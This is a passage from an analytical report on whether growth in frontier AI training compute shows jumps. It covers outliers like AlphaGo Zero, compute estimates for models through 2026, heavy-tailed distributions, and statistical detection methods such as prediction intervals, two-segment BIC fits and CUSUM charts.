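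They also described something like a step in late 2015, when companies began training a group of models, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo, with 2 to 3 OOM more compute than the existing trend. Compute for these large models then doubled about every 10 months, while compute for other models kept growing at its earlier rate. At 0.6 OOM a year, the rate they found for ordinary models, a step of that size is 3 to 5 years of progress. It would easily count as extreme by the 1 OOM standard but fall far short of AI Impacts' lower cut-off.

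The evidence for this step depends partly on how Sevilla and colleagues sorted the models. They compared each model's compute, on a logarithmic scale, with that of models published around the same time. They dropped five models that were more than 2 standard deviations below the average, mostly from new fields such as poker, and classed those more than 0.76 standard deviations above it as large-scale. This cut-off is lenient, since about 22% of a normal distribution lies above it, and 19 of the 79 models from 2016 to 2022 exceeded it. They chose it to match a group of large models they had already picked out by eye, so it isn't independent evidence that the group exists. Lower cut-offs changed the group's doubling time only slightly. They preferred to explain the data with two trends, partly because spending had risen so sharply, but said they weren't confident in the distinction.

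### The AlphaGo outliers

Two DeepMind programs from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, had an outsized effect on these early trends. OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, which made growth look steep. A 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov started from AlphaGo Zero and found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute. Growth therefore seemed to have stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years.

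Sevilla and colleagues tested how the two AlphaGo programs affected the trend in record-setting models, which are those that used more compute than any model before them. According to their text, the doubling time after 2015 was about a year with the two programs and close to the earlier pace without them. Their table shows a smaller difference, 8.5 months with them and 7.5 without. Removing the programs also increased the number of records from seven to nine, because several later models had used more compute than everything except the AlphaGo programs. An outlier can therefore hide the growth that follows it. A model 1.5 OOM above the trend would keep others from setting a record for about two years, even if they grew at the usual rate.

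For these reasons, the paper warns against fitting a trend to record-setters alone, because outliers are likely to dominate it. But the largest models matter most for oversight, and a trend fitted to all notable models may not describe them. Epoch AI's frontier trend is a reasonable compromise because it follows the five largest models at any given time, so no single model can determine the line.

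The AlphaGo figures may have been wrong. Epoch AI's table now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5×10²⁰ FLOP, hundreds of times less than the figure used in the earlier studies, and gives no reason for the revision. On this figure, AlphaGo Zero used 1,400 times as much compute as AlexNet, not 300,000 times. It wouldn't have been a record, because Google's translation system GNMT had used ten times as much a year earlier. GPT-3 would have used nearly 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, so the stall after 2017 would also disappear.

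The same table weakens the case for a step in 2015. It includes SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014 trained with 3.0×10²⁰ FLOP, nearly as much as the first version of AlphaGo used ten months later. From SNM-skip to GNMT, the record rose 22-fold in 22 months, or about 5.5 times a year, close to today's trend. An observer therefore needs to check a surprising model's compute estimate and look for earlier models that the dataset may have missed before treating the model as a jump.

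### How the trend has held since

Later data support the growth rate from the 2022 study. Its doubling time of about 5.6 months for all models since 2010 is equivalent to growth of 4.4 times a year. Epoch AI later fitted a line to 428 notable models from 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 4.7 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2, although the headline on its page gives 4.4. The line explains only 60% of the variation, so individual models often lie far from it.

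Evidence from 2026 suggests slower growth at the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times estimate of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. This estimate is within the range calculated earlier from the model's reported GPUs, if OpenAI trained in 16-bit arithmetic. It is about twice the estimate for Grok 4, released 14 months before, whereas the trend implies more than a sixfold increase over that period. A larger run may have gone unreported.

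Anthropic's models appear to be even further below the line. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning. The trend rose from about 10²⁷ to 5×10²⁷ FLOP during 2026, so these models used less than about a tenth of the trend level at the start of the year and less than about a fiftieth at the end. The disclosure doesn't cover every model, however, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to the post that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models may have used more.

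### Were GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 jumps?

The table compares five models with two baselines, one starting from the previous record and the other from GPT-3. Both baselines grow at 0.7 OOM a year. Most of the compute figures come from Epoch AI's table of notable models. The GPT-5 figure is the later database estimate, and the GPT-6 Astra figure is the New York Times estimate.

| Model | FLOP | Multiple of previous record | Residual from previous record (OOM) | Residual from GPT-3 (OOM) |
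|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1×10²⁵ | 7.8 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 2.1×10²⁶ | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0×10²⁶ | 1.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.3×10²⁵ | 0.1 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about 10²⁷ | 2.0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

None of them comes near +1 OOM. GPT-4 is the closest, about seven months ahead of schedule measured from Minerva, the Google mathematics model that held the previous record. But Minerva was 0.5 OOM below the line from GPT-3, so GPT-4's lead mostly brought the record back toward that earlier line. Even at 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP, the most its reported chips could have completed, GPT-4 would have been 0.9 OOM above the line from Minerva.

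GPT-4.5 came out ten days after Grok 3, which this table lists at 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used 4.0×10²⁶ FLOP, the higher estimate, it narrowly set a record and was almost exactly on trend. If it used 1.4×10²⁷ FLOP, the top of its plausible range, it would have been about 0.6 OOM above the trend line extended from Grok 3, or ten months ahead of trend.

Grok 4 set a record, but a new record does not by itself count as a jump. On these estimates, Grok 4 raised the record by about 40% in the five months after Grok 3, less than the near doubling expected at fivefold yearly growth.

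### Whether a drop should count

GPT-5 was trained with about an eighth as much compute as Grok 4, which came out a month earlier. This drop isn't a jump under the definition used here, which counts only departures above the trend. A list of record-setting models wouldn't show the drop, because it would leave out any model that used less compute than an earlier one.

The drop in GPT-5's total compute still matters because progress continued despite it, which shows that compute had become a weaker guide to ability. Epoch AI estimates that new reinforcement-learning methods let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. It also found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, although the largest runs grew much faster.

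A drop in training compute can also make the next model look like a jump. GPT-6 Astra used about 16 times as much compute as GPT-5, which was released 13 months earlier. This puts it 0.45 OOM above a trend line drawn from GPT-5, but 0.5 OOM below one drawn from Grok 4. Transformer notes that earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. OpenAI thus reached that level one generation late, with GPT-6 Astra.

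Anthropic may soon provide a similar case. It has delayed a large pretraining run until January 2027, and Nesov guesses that the run will use about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP. That would be at least 15 times the compute used for most Claude models released in 2026, but only about a quarter of the compute expected by that month if growth from Grok 4 were fivefold a year.

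## Heavy tails in compute data

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than an exponential curve as the value rises. Human heights have a thin tail, because even the tallest adults are less than twice the average height, while city sizes have a heavy one. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) notes that the average American city, town or village had 8,226 people in 2000, although many Americans live in cities hundreds of times larger.

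The best-known heavy-tailed distribution is the power law, whose density above some minimum *x*ₘᵢₙ is proportional to *x*^(−*α*). The chance of exceeding *x* is then:

P(X ≥ *x*) = (*x* ÷ *x*ₘᵢₙ)^(1 − *α*)

With *α* = 2.5, a value has a 3% chance of being at least 10 times the minimum and a 0.1% chance of being at least 100 times the minimum. An exponential distribution with the same 3% chance at 10 times would give a chance of about 3 in 10¹⁷ at 100 times. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed, has a tail that falls faster than the power law's but more slowly than the exponential's. *Self-regulated emergence of heavy-tailed weight distributions in evolving complex network architectures* (2025) classifies the lognormal as heavy-tailed because its tail falls more slowly than an exponential.

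In AI training, "heavy tails" can describe either the sizes of training runs in FLOP or their residuals from the growth trend, and people often confuse the two. Heavy-tailed sizes only mean that some runs are far larger than others, which is expected after years of fivefold growth. The chance of a jump depends on the residuals.

Whether compute data are heavy-tailed also depends on the scale. If residuals in orders of magnitude are normally distributed, the corresponding multiples of expected compute are lognormal, and so heavy-tailed. When monitoring for jumps, it is therefore useful to test whether residuals on the logarithmic scale have a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

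### How growth alone imitates a heavy tail

Suppose training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁷ FLOP in ten years, and ten models appear each year, all exactly on the trend. Every order of magnitude then contains about 14 of the 100 models. The mean is about 200 times the median, and the ten newest models account for 80% of the compute. A histogram of these sizes would look heavy-tailed even though every model's residual from the trend is zero.

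*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) gives the general rule. If size grows in proportion to e^(*bt*) and the number of items at time *t* is proportional to e^(*at*), the density of sizes is:

p(*x*) ∝ *x*^(−1 + *a*/*b*)

When models appear at a constant rate over time, *a* is zero and the density is proportional to 1/*x*, so the models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the number of models grew by 50% each year and compute grew fivefold, the exponent would be about −0.75, and a larger share of the models would be near the top of the compute range.

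When *a* is negative, the same algebra gives a true power law. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes a model by Reed and Hughes in which populations grow exponentially and each has a constant chance of dying out. Their sizes when they die out follow a power law, although none of them grew at an unusual rate.

Sizes also vary widely within a single year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, studied 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023 and found it unclear which standard distribution, if any, fits their sizes. In 2023, five models were within 0.5 OOM of the largest model to date, six were 0.5 to 1 OOM below it, and six were 1 to 1.5 OOM below it. This distribution is nearly flat on a logarithmic scale, though those for 2021 and 2022 were less even. Growth during the year explains part of the spread, and differences in developers' budgets probably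 explain much of the rest.

### Removing the trend

To study departures from the trend, an analyst fits a line to the logarithms of the compute figures and examines the residuals. These depend on which models are included in the fit. For 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues' line for 19 large-scale models explained 66% of the variation, while their line for all 79 models explained 33%. If the models were spread evenly over those years, the residuals had a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude for the large-scale models and 1.3 for the full set.

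A straight line also assumes that an unusual year leaves no trace in later ones. In a random walk, by contrast, each year's growth starts from wherever the series has reached, so surprises accumulate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that a random walk forecast technology costs better than several alternatives. In its simplest version, the typical forecast error after *τ* years is:

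error = *K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Here *K* is the scatter in yearly growth and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the growth rate. With *K* = 0.3 OOM and *m* = 5, the typical forecast error is 0.33 OOM after one year and 0.66 OOM after three. A model 1 OOM above a three-year-old forecast would be about 1.5 typical errors away. If compute instead followed a fixed trend line with the same scatter, the model would be more than three typical errors away.

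### How much the shape matters

Student's *t* distribution is a convenient heavy-tailed alternative to the normal distribution. It is also bell-shaped but has more probability far from the centre. The chance of exceeding a large value *x* falls in proportion to *x* to the power −*ν*, where *ν* is the number of degrees of freedom, so a smaller *ν* means a heavier tail. With *ν* above about 30, the curve is close to normal except in its far tail.

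The table gives the chance that a model lies at least a given distance above the trend, for residuals with a scale of 0.3 OOM.

| Residual (OOM) | Multiple of expected compute | Normal curve | Student *t*, *ν* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.8% | 9.7% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 4 in 10,000 | 2.2% |
| 1.5 | 32 | 3 in 10 million | 8 in 1,000 |
| 2.0 | 100 | 1 in 76 billion | 3 in 1,000 |

The two curves differ by a factor of two at 0.5 OOM and by a factor of about 27,000 at 1.5 OOM. If 15 frontier models appeared each year, the normal curve would imply a residual of 1.5 OOM about once every 230,000 years, and the *t* curve would imply one about once every nine years.

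The comparison slightly exaggerates how much heavier the *t* curve's tail is, because with *ν* = 3 its standard deviation is 1.7 times its scale. If both curves had a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, the *t* curve would still give a probability of 1.6 in 1,000 at 1.5 OOM, more than 5,000 times the normal curve's figure.

The scale matters nearly as much as the shape. With a scale of 0.54 OOM, a normal curve gives about a 3 in 1,000 chance of a residual above 1.5 OOM, compared with 8 in 1,000 for the *t* curve. A mixture of normal curves can come closer to the *t* curve. If 90% of models have residuals with a scale of 0.3 OOM and the other 10% have residuals with a scale of 1 OOM, the chance is 7 in 1,000.

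A forecaster may need the *t* distribution even if the underlying shocks are normal. Farmer and Lafond assume normal shocks, but show that errors divided by a scatter estimated from *m* past changes follow a *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, because a small sample can make the scatter look too small. The chance of an error at least five times the estimated typical error in a given direction is about 4 in 1,000 with five past changes and about 4 in 100,000 with 20. Fitting a normal curve to a short compute series therefore understates the risk of an extreme jump, whatever the true shape of the tail.

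### Estimating the tail from data

The Hill estimator measures the exponent of a power law from the *n* values above a chosen threshold:

*α* = 1 + *n* ÷ Σ ln(*xᵢ* ÷ *x*ₘᵢₙ)

The estimate's standard error is about (*α* − 1)/√*n*. The method assumes that values above the threshold follow a power law, but it doesn't test this. For the invented series of 100 models on a perfect trend, it gives *α* = 1.1 with the threshold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.9 with the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. If the data followed a true power law, the estimate would stay about the same as the threshold changed, so an analyst should always try several thresholds.

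The estimator applies to jumps when *x* is the ratio of actual to expected compute. Suppose five models are more than 0.5 OOM above the trend, and they exceed that threshold by 0.25 OOM on average. The estimate is then *α* = 2.7, which gives a model past the threshold a 1.8% chance of being at least 1.5 OOM above the trend. But the standard error is 0.8, and moving *α* up or down by that much changes the chance to 0.3% or 11%, respectively.

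Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest and smallest observations, offers a more flexible curve. For most common distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > *y*) = (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape. A positive *ξ* means a power-law tail, and for a *t* distribution *ξ* equals 1/*ν*. At *ξ* = 0 the formula becomes an exponential, which is the limiting case for the normal curve. A negative *ξ* means the tail stops at a finite maximum, *σ*/|*ξ*| above the threshold. *Thresholded Power Law Size Distributions of Instabilities in Astrophysics* (2015) uses the heavy-tailed version, written as a power law with a constant added to *x*, which becomes the ordinary power law when that constant is zero.

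The approximation requires a high threshold, and the usual error estimates assume independent observations. AI developers watch one another and buy the same generations of chips, so their residuals are unlikely to be independent. Even with independent data, the standard error of *ξ* is about (1 + *ξ*)/√*n* for *n* excesses over the threshold, so distinguishing *ξ* = 1/3 (the value for three degrees of freedom) from zero at two standard errors takes about 64 excesses.

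Clauset and colleagues devised a procedure for judging whether a power law fits at all:

1. Choose the threshold that minimises the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted power law, and estimate *α* above it.
2. Generate about 2,500 artificial datasets from the fitted model and fit each one in the same way. If no more than 10% of them fit as badly as the real data, reject the power law.
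3. Compare the power law with a rival such as the lognormal by calculating the logarithm of the ratio of their likelihoods. A positive value favours the power law, but only if it is large relative to its expected random variation.

The third step matters because a power law can pass the second simply because there are too few data to reject it. In their simulations with 100 or fewer observations, a power law passed the test on average even when the data came from a lognormal or an exponential distribution. The comparison of likelihoods can also fail to favor either distribution. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) compared a power law with a lognormal in 145 fits to data from the language model GPT2-Large, and all 145 comparisons were inconclusive.

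### How few observations the frontier supplies

Sevilla and colleagues had data on 16 to 19 large-scale models, depending on the period. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for 2025 to 2028 are for 14 to 16 new models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest. The table assumes 15 new models a year and treats the highest tenth of residuals as the tail. The first three requirements come from Clauset and colleagues.

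| Task | Values needed in the tail | Frontier models needed | Years at 15 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate *α* with a known threshold | 50 | 500 | 33 |
| Tell a power law from a lognormal or exponential | over 100 | over 1,000 | over 67 |
| Locate the threshold from the data | about 1,000 | 10,000 | 670 |
| Tell *ξ* = 1/3 from zero | 64 | 640 | 43 |

These requirements are rules of thumb. Clauset and colleagues deliberately used a difficult case to test how well they could locate the threshold, and fewer data points would be enough if the break were sharper. But a few dozen frontier models would still be too few under any reasonable adjustment.

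Adding smaller models enlarges the sample but mixes groups with different scatter, which can create a heavy tail even if no group has one. Defining the tail more broadly also adds values, but many would come from the middle of the distribution, which carries little information about extremes. For the foreseeable future, the assumed shape of the tail will have to come mostly from outside the frontier data.

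### Evidence from firms and technologies

Company growth has heavy tails on a logarithmic scale. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud, 2024) found that about once in every 1,000 cases, a listed American company's sales rise or fall by a factor of more than 150 in a year. Such changes would be nearly impossible if growth followed a normal curve.

The tails are heavy partly because companies differ in volatility. Larger companies have steadier sales, and pooling them with smaller ones gives a heavy tail even if each company's growth is normally distributed. But when Moran and colleagues simulated this mixture, its tail was still too thin to match the data. They also divided each company's growth by its own volatility, and the tails remained heavy at every company size. The tails thinned slowly as growth was measured over longer periods.

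*The Growth of Business Firms*, by Fu, Pammolli and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in 189,303 pharmaceutical products, the companies that sold them, listed American firms and the economies of 195 countries. In each case, the density of logarithmic growth rates, *g*, fell roughly as *g*⁻³ in the tails, the same rate as a *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom. If compute residuals followed that distribution with a scale of 0.3 OOM, the chance of a residual of at least 1.5 OOM would be about 2%. However, the *g*⁻³ pattern holds only over a limited range of growth rates in the paper's model, so extending it to extreme values is risky.

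Technology costs behave more regularly. Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of 53 improving technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals, from each past year using only the data available by then. Most of their tests used six years of data for each forecast and looked up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The rescaled errors were consistent with the predicted *t* distribution, provided that the model allowed part of one year's surprise to carry over into the next. They concluded there was "little evidence for heavy tails".

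That conclusion rests on an indirect test. Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with shocks drawn from *t* distributions with three and seven degrees of freedom, and found that heavy tails increased errors mainly at short horizons. The real errors were too large at long horizons as well, so heavy tails couldn't be the main explanation. But one and two years ahead, the real errors were still somewhat larger than their best model predicted, and at one year they were at the edge of its 95% range. Heavy-tailed shocks would mainly increase errors at these short horizons, which matter most for preparing for the next AI model.

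A different forecasting method might not have avoided the largest errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with those based on cumulative production. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are more volatile. At fivefold yearly growth, their two fitted curves give yearly scatters of 0.31 and 0.54 OOM. This is a long extrapolation from costs to compute, and the fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, improved by a factor of only 2.3 a year. Still, it suggests that 0.3 OOM is a low estimate of the scale.

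Training compute probably resembles company sales more than technology costs. Many of the cost series are yearly averages, which smooth out individual surprises, whereas one company's decision can determine the size of the largest training run. Fu and colleagues attribute the extreme growth rates mainly to companies with one or a few products, and a developer that trains one very large model a year is similar. But developers have to order chips and power long in advance, which should make compute steadier than a new product's sales. The *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom is a reasonable cautious assumption, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

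### Tests on AI data

No published study appears to have tested whether residuals from the growth trend in training compute are heavy-tailed. The closest result, in *How Green Can AI Be?* (Morand, Ligozat and Névéol, 2024), concerns the residuals between two ways of calculating the GPU-hours used to train a model. One multiplies the number of chips by the training duration, and the other divides training compute by the chip's peak performance. Across 87 models, these residuals were consistent with a normal distribution (Shapiro–Wilk test, p = 0.24).

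This is weak evidence about jumps, because both counts describe the same run and would rise together if a developer trained an unusually large model. Morand and colleagues also left out anomalies, such as fine-tuned models for which one count covered the base model and the other only the fine-tuning. That was sensible for their purpose, but removing outliers makes the tail more likely to look thin in any later test. Studies of compute trends that drop the AlphaGo programs have the same problem.

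Errors in the compute estimates are another obstacle. If errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI's "Confident" grade (a factor of 3 either way) corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.29 OOM, about as large as the total scatter assumed in the earlier examples. The standard deviation is 0.61 OOM for "Likely" estimates and 0.91 OOM for "Speculative" ones.

Morand and colleagues' July 2024 copy of the database had compute estimates for 116 Confident, 65 Likely and 36 Speculative models, plus 169 without a grade. With the three grades mixed in those proportions, an estimate has about a 1 in 100 chance of being at least 1.5 OOM too high. That is more than the 8 in 1,000 from the *t* curve, so the database could show a heavy tail even if every developer stayed exactly on the trend. A fair test would use only the 116 models with Confident estimates, few of which are at the frontier.

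### Whether physical limits cut off the tail

A *t* distribution gives some probability to a run of any size, but chips, electricity and money are finite. If the trend stands at 7.5×10²⁷ FLOP in March 2027, a run 1.5 OOM above it would need 2.4×10²⁹ FLOP, nearly seven times what OpenAI's entire estimated capacity could complete in 100 days. If OpenAI still has 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute, finishing the run in that time would take between two-thirds and all of the world's working AI compute. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation, the run would cost about $220 billion.

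Kumar and Manning's data suggest a similar limit. In most years, the largest run used between 10% and 46% of all the training compute they recorded. Using all of it would have made that run 2 to 10 times larger, an increase of 0.3 to 1 OOM. Diverting compute from experiments and inference could raise that limit, but not indefinitely.

The objection is correct about the far end of the tail. The 8 in 1,000 chance of a 1.5 OOM residual for March 2027 is almost certainly too high, and the figure for 2 OOM is meaningless. In extreme value theory terms, the true *ξ* for such large excesses is negative.

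But the limit is a fixed number of FLOP, so its distance from the trend depends on the baseline. OpenAI's full capacity would allow a run about 0.7 OOM above the trend drawn from Grok 4. The same run would be 1.2 OOM above a trend drawn from GPT-6 Astra (about 10²⁷ FLOP) with the same growth rate. If the frontier has slowed while chip stocks have kept growing, there is more room for a jump than the older trend suggests.

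The shape of the tail still matters below the limit. If nothing can exceed the trend by more than 1.2 OOM, the chance of a residual between 1 and 1.2 OOM is about 4 in 10,000 under the normal curve and about 80 in 10,000 under the *t* curve with *ν* = 3, a difference of a factor of about 20.

Training data are a less certain limit. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the available text, images, audio and video could support training runs of 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² FLOP. The ends of this range are 0.9 and 4.4 orders of magnitude, respectively, above the trend value for March 2027.

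Estimates of these limits should use the hardware that exists when a run begins. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) does this by subtracting the training time from each model's publication date, then comparing the model's computing needs with the largest machines then available. A forecaster can then assign zero probability to runs larger than those machines could complete, use a *t* distribution for smaller runs, and recalculate the limit as new sites open.

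## Statistical methods for detecting a jump

Detection methods compare each new observation with an expected trend on a logarithmic scale, and raise an alarm when the difference passes a limit chosen in advance. If the limit is so low that every surprise triggers an alarm, most alarms will be due to noise. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but delays detection, and waiting for certainty leaves no time to prepare.

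### False alarms and delay

An alarm's performance is measured by the average time between false alarms when nothing has changed and the average delay between a real change and the alarm. Raising the alarm's threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. Only more or better data can improve both at once, but developers train about 15 frontier models a year, and the compute used for many of them is poorly known.

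The right limit on false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. One false alarm a year does little harm if an alarm only prompts an analyst to recheck an estimate, but even one a decade may be too many if an alarm delays a model's release.

The table shows how five common methods deal with the three kinds of jump.

| Method | Single outlier | Step in level | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line with prediction interval | At once, if large | At once, if large | Slowly |
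| Two-segment fit | Poorly | In hindsight | In hindsight |
| CUSUM chart of growth | At once, if large | At once, if large | After several quarters |
| Bayesian online detection | Only if the model allows for outliers | Yes | After several quarters |
| Record counts | No | Weakly | Slowly |

### Trend lines with prediction intervals

The simplest method fits a line to past models and asks whether the next one falls inside a prediction interval, the range that should contain a new observation with a given probability. For a model released at time *t*, the interval is:

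predicted value ± *q* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*t* − *t̄*)² ÷ Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the residuals, *n* is the number of past models, *t̄* is their average date, and *q* comes from a *t* distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom. The last term under the root widens the interval as the forecast moves away from the data.

Suppose a trend line is fitted to ten models released at half-year intervals, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM. Six months after the last model, the upper end of a 90% prediction interval is 0.68 OOM above the trend line, or 4.7 times the expected compute. About one on-trend model in 20 would exceed that limit, which at 15 models a year means about three false alarms every four years. A limit of 1 OOM would reduce this to about one every five years. A rate of one false alarm per 1,000 models would require a limit of 1.6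 OOM, or 43 times the expected compute. These figures assume that the scatter is normally distributed, and heavier tails would make false alarms more frequent.

Ordinary regression also understates jumps, because an extreme model pulls the fitted line towards itself. If nine of the ten models lie exactly on a trend of 0.7 OOM a year and the last is 1.5 OOM above it, the fitted slope rises to 0.86 OOM a year. The last model then appears to be only 0.98 OOM above the line, about a third less than the actual jump.

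Robust regression limits this pull. One such method, Theil–Sen, calculates the slope between every pair of models and takes the median. In the same example, 36 of the 45 pairs leave out the extreme model and have a slope of exactly 0.7, so the median is 0.7 and the full 1.5 OOM remains visible. Fitting the line only to earlier models also works for the newest observation, but doesn't protect against outliers already in the data.

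A prediction interval detects a large outlier or step as soon as the first unusual model appears, but can't distinguish between the two. It is slow to detect an increase in the growth rate, because each new model is only slightly further above the old trend line than the last, and refitting the line each time hides part of the change.

### Two-segment fits

To find out whether growth has changed, an analyst can compare a single line with one that bends:

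log₁₀(training compute) = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *τ*)

The fitted trend has growth rate *b* before the change point *τ* and *b* + *c* after it. Adding a constant *d* to the trend after *τ* also allows a step in level. A computer fits the trend for many candidate dates for *τ* and keeps the date that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the comparison has to penalise its extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this:

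BIC = *n* ln(RSS ÷ *n*) + *k* ln *n*

RSS is the sum of squared residuals and *k* is the number of parameters. The model with the lower BIC is better, and a difference of *D* corresponds roughly to odds of e^(*D*/2) in its favour. With 17 observations, a bend that adds two parameters has to reduce the RSS by at least 28% to lower the BIC. The Akaike criterion (AIC) replaces ln *n* with 2, which penalises extra parameters less when there are more than seven observations.

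In cross-validation, the analyst fits each curve to part of the series, uses it to predict the rest and compares the curves' errors. This tests prediction directly, but in a short series the result can depend on a few AI models.

### Epoch AI's fit of frontier training compute

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) applied both tests to 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. It compared a straight line with a bent line, a line with a step, and a hyperbolic curve, requiring at least ten models on each side of any break. It then repeated the analysis on 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are artificial datasets drawn at random, with replacement, from the real one.

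For all notable models, the straight line had the best BIC. Compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6), and the bent line beat the straight one in only 42% of the samples.

For frontier models, however, defined here as those among the ten largest when released, a line with a bend around 2018 has a BIC 21 lower than a single line and is preferred in every bootstrap sample. The single line gives growth of 5.3 times a year, while the bent line gives 4.2 times a year after the bend (3.6 to 4.9). These figures exclude AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowers the bent line's recent growth to 3.3 times a year, and a line with a step then fits better than the bent line.

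A BIC difference of 21 implies odds of tens of thousands to one in favour of the bend, but adding the bend reduced the average squared prediction error in cross-validation only from 0.53 to 0.51. The evidence for some change is good, but the bend could have occurred at any time between October 2016 and August 2019. For models from Google DeepMind, a step had the better BIC but the straight line predicted better in cross-validation, and Epoch AI kept the straight line.

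The largest language models showed a similar pattern. A single line fitted to their training compute gives growth of about tenfold a year from 2017 to 2024, but a line that bends around mid-2020, when they caught up with the rest of the frontier, fits better. After the bend, growth was 5 times a year (3.1 to 7.3). Epoch AI concluded that 4 to 5 times a year best summarizes recent growth. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives 1×10²⁵ to 3×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, compared with an estimate of 2×10²⁵. For Google's Gemini Ultra, it gives 4×10²⁵ to 8×10²⁵, compared with an estimate of 5×10²⁵.

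The study also shows that such fits would be slow to reveal a new change. Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4 times a year using only the notable models released after February 2022, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. Even with more than two years of data, the fit could not rule out a sharp slowdown or a more than twofold increase in the annual growth factor.

### Epoch AI's studies of capability

Epoch AI has also looked for a change in how fast AI capabilities improve. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. Of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI kept the 17 that set a new high score and tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend in their trend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, when progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Adding the bend lowered the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which gives odds of about 6 to 1 in favor of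 a bend. The trend with a bend also had the lower BIC in about 80% of 2,000 bootstrap samples.

Epoch AI's interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because the fit required the two segments to meet. If scores rose in a step and then grew faster, a continuous line would have to start bending before the step.

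Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for this. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, on four measures:

- the ECI
- the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time
- an index of mathematics tests
- an index from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code

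Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates real forecasting. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted all later results, then added one observation and repeated. It compared the curves mainly by their error over the next six months, a horizon chosen before the analysis. It also dropped individual observations, or blocks of them, to check whether a different curve came out best.

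Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit for them used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. The reasoning models showed a one-off rise and then progressed two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the study couldn't determine the current growth rate precisely. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

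The best-performing statistical model used information that an alarm wouldn't have. Epoch AI sorted AI models by whether they reason, and the importance of that distinction became clear only after the change. The three measures that accelerated also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have focused their reinforcement learning. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

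### The CUSUM chart

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s, adds up small surprises until they become too large to ignore. Let *xₜ* be the growth in frontier compute during quarter *t*, in OOM. For a trend of 0.7 OOM a year, the expected growth is 0.175 a quarter. The chart starts at zero and follows this rule:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *xₜ* − 0.175 − 0.0875)

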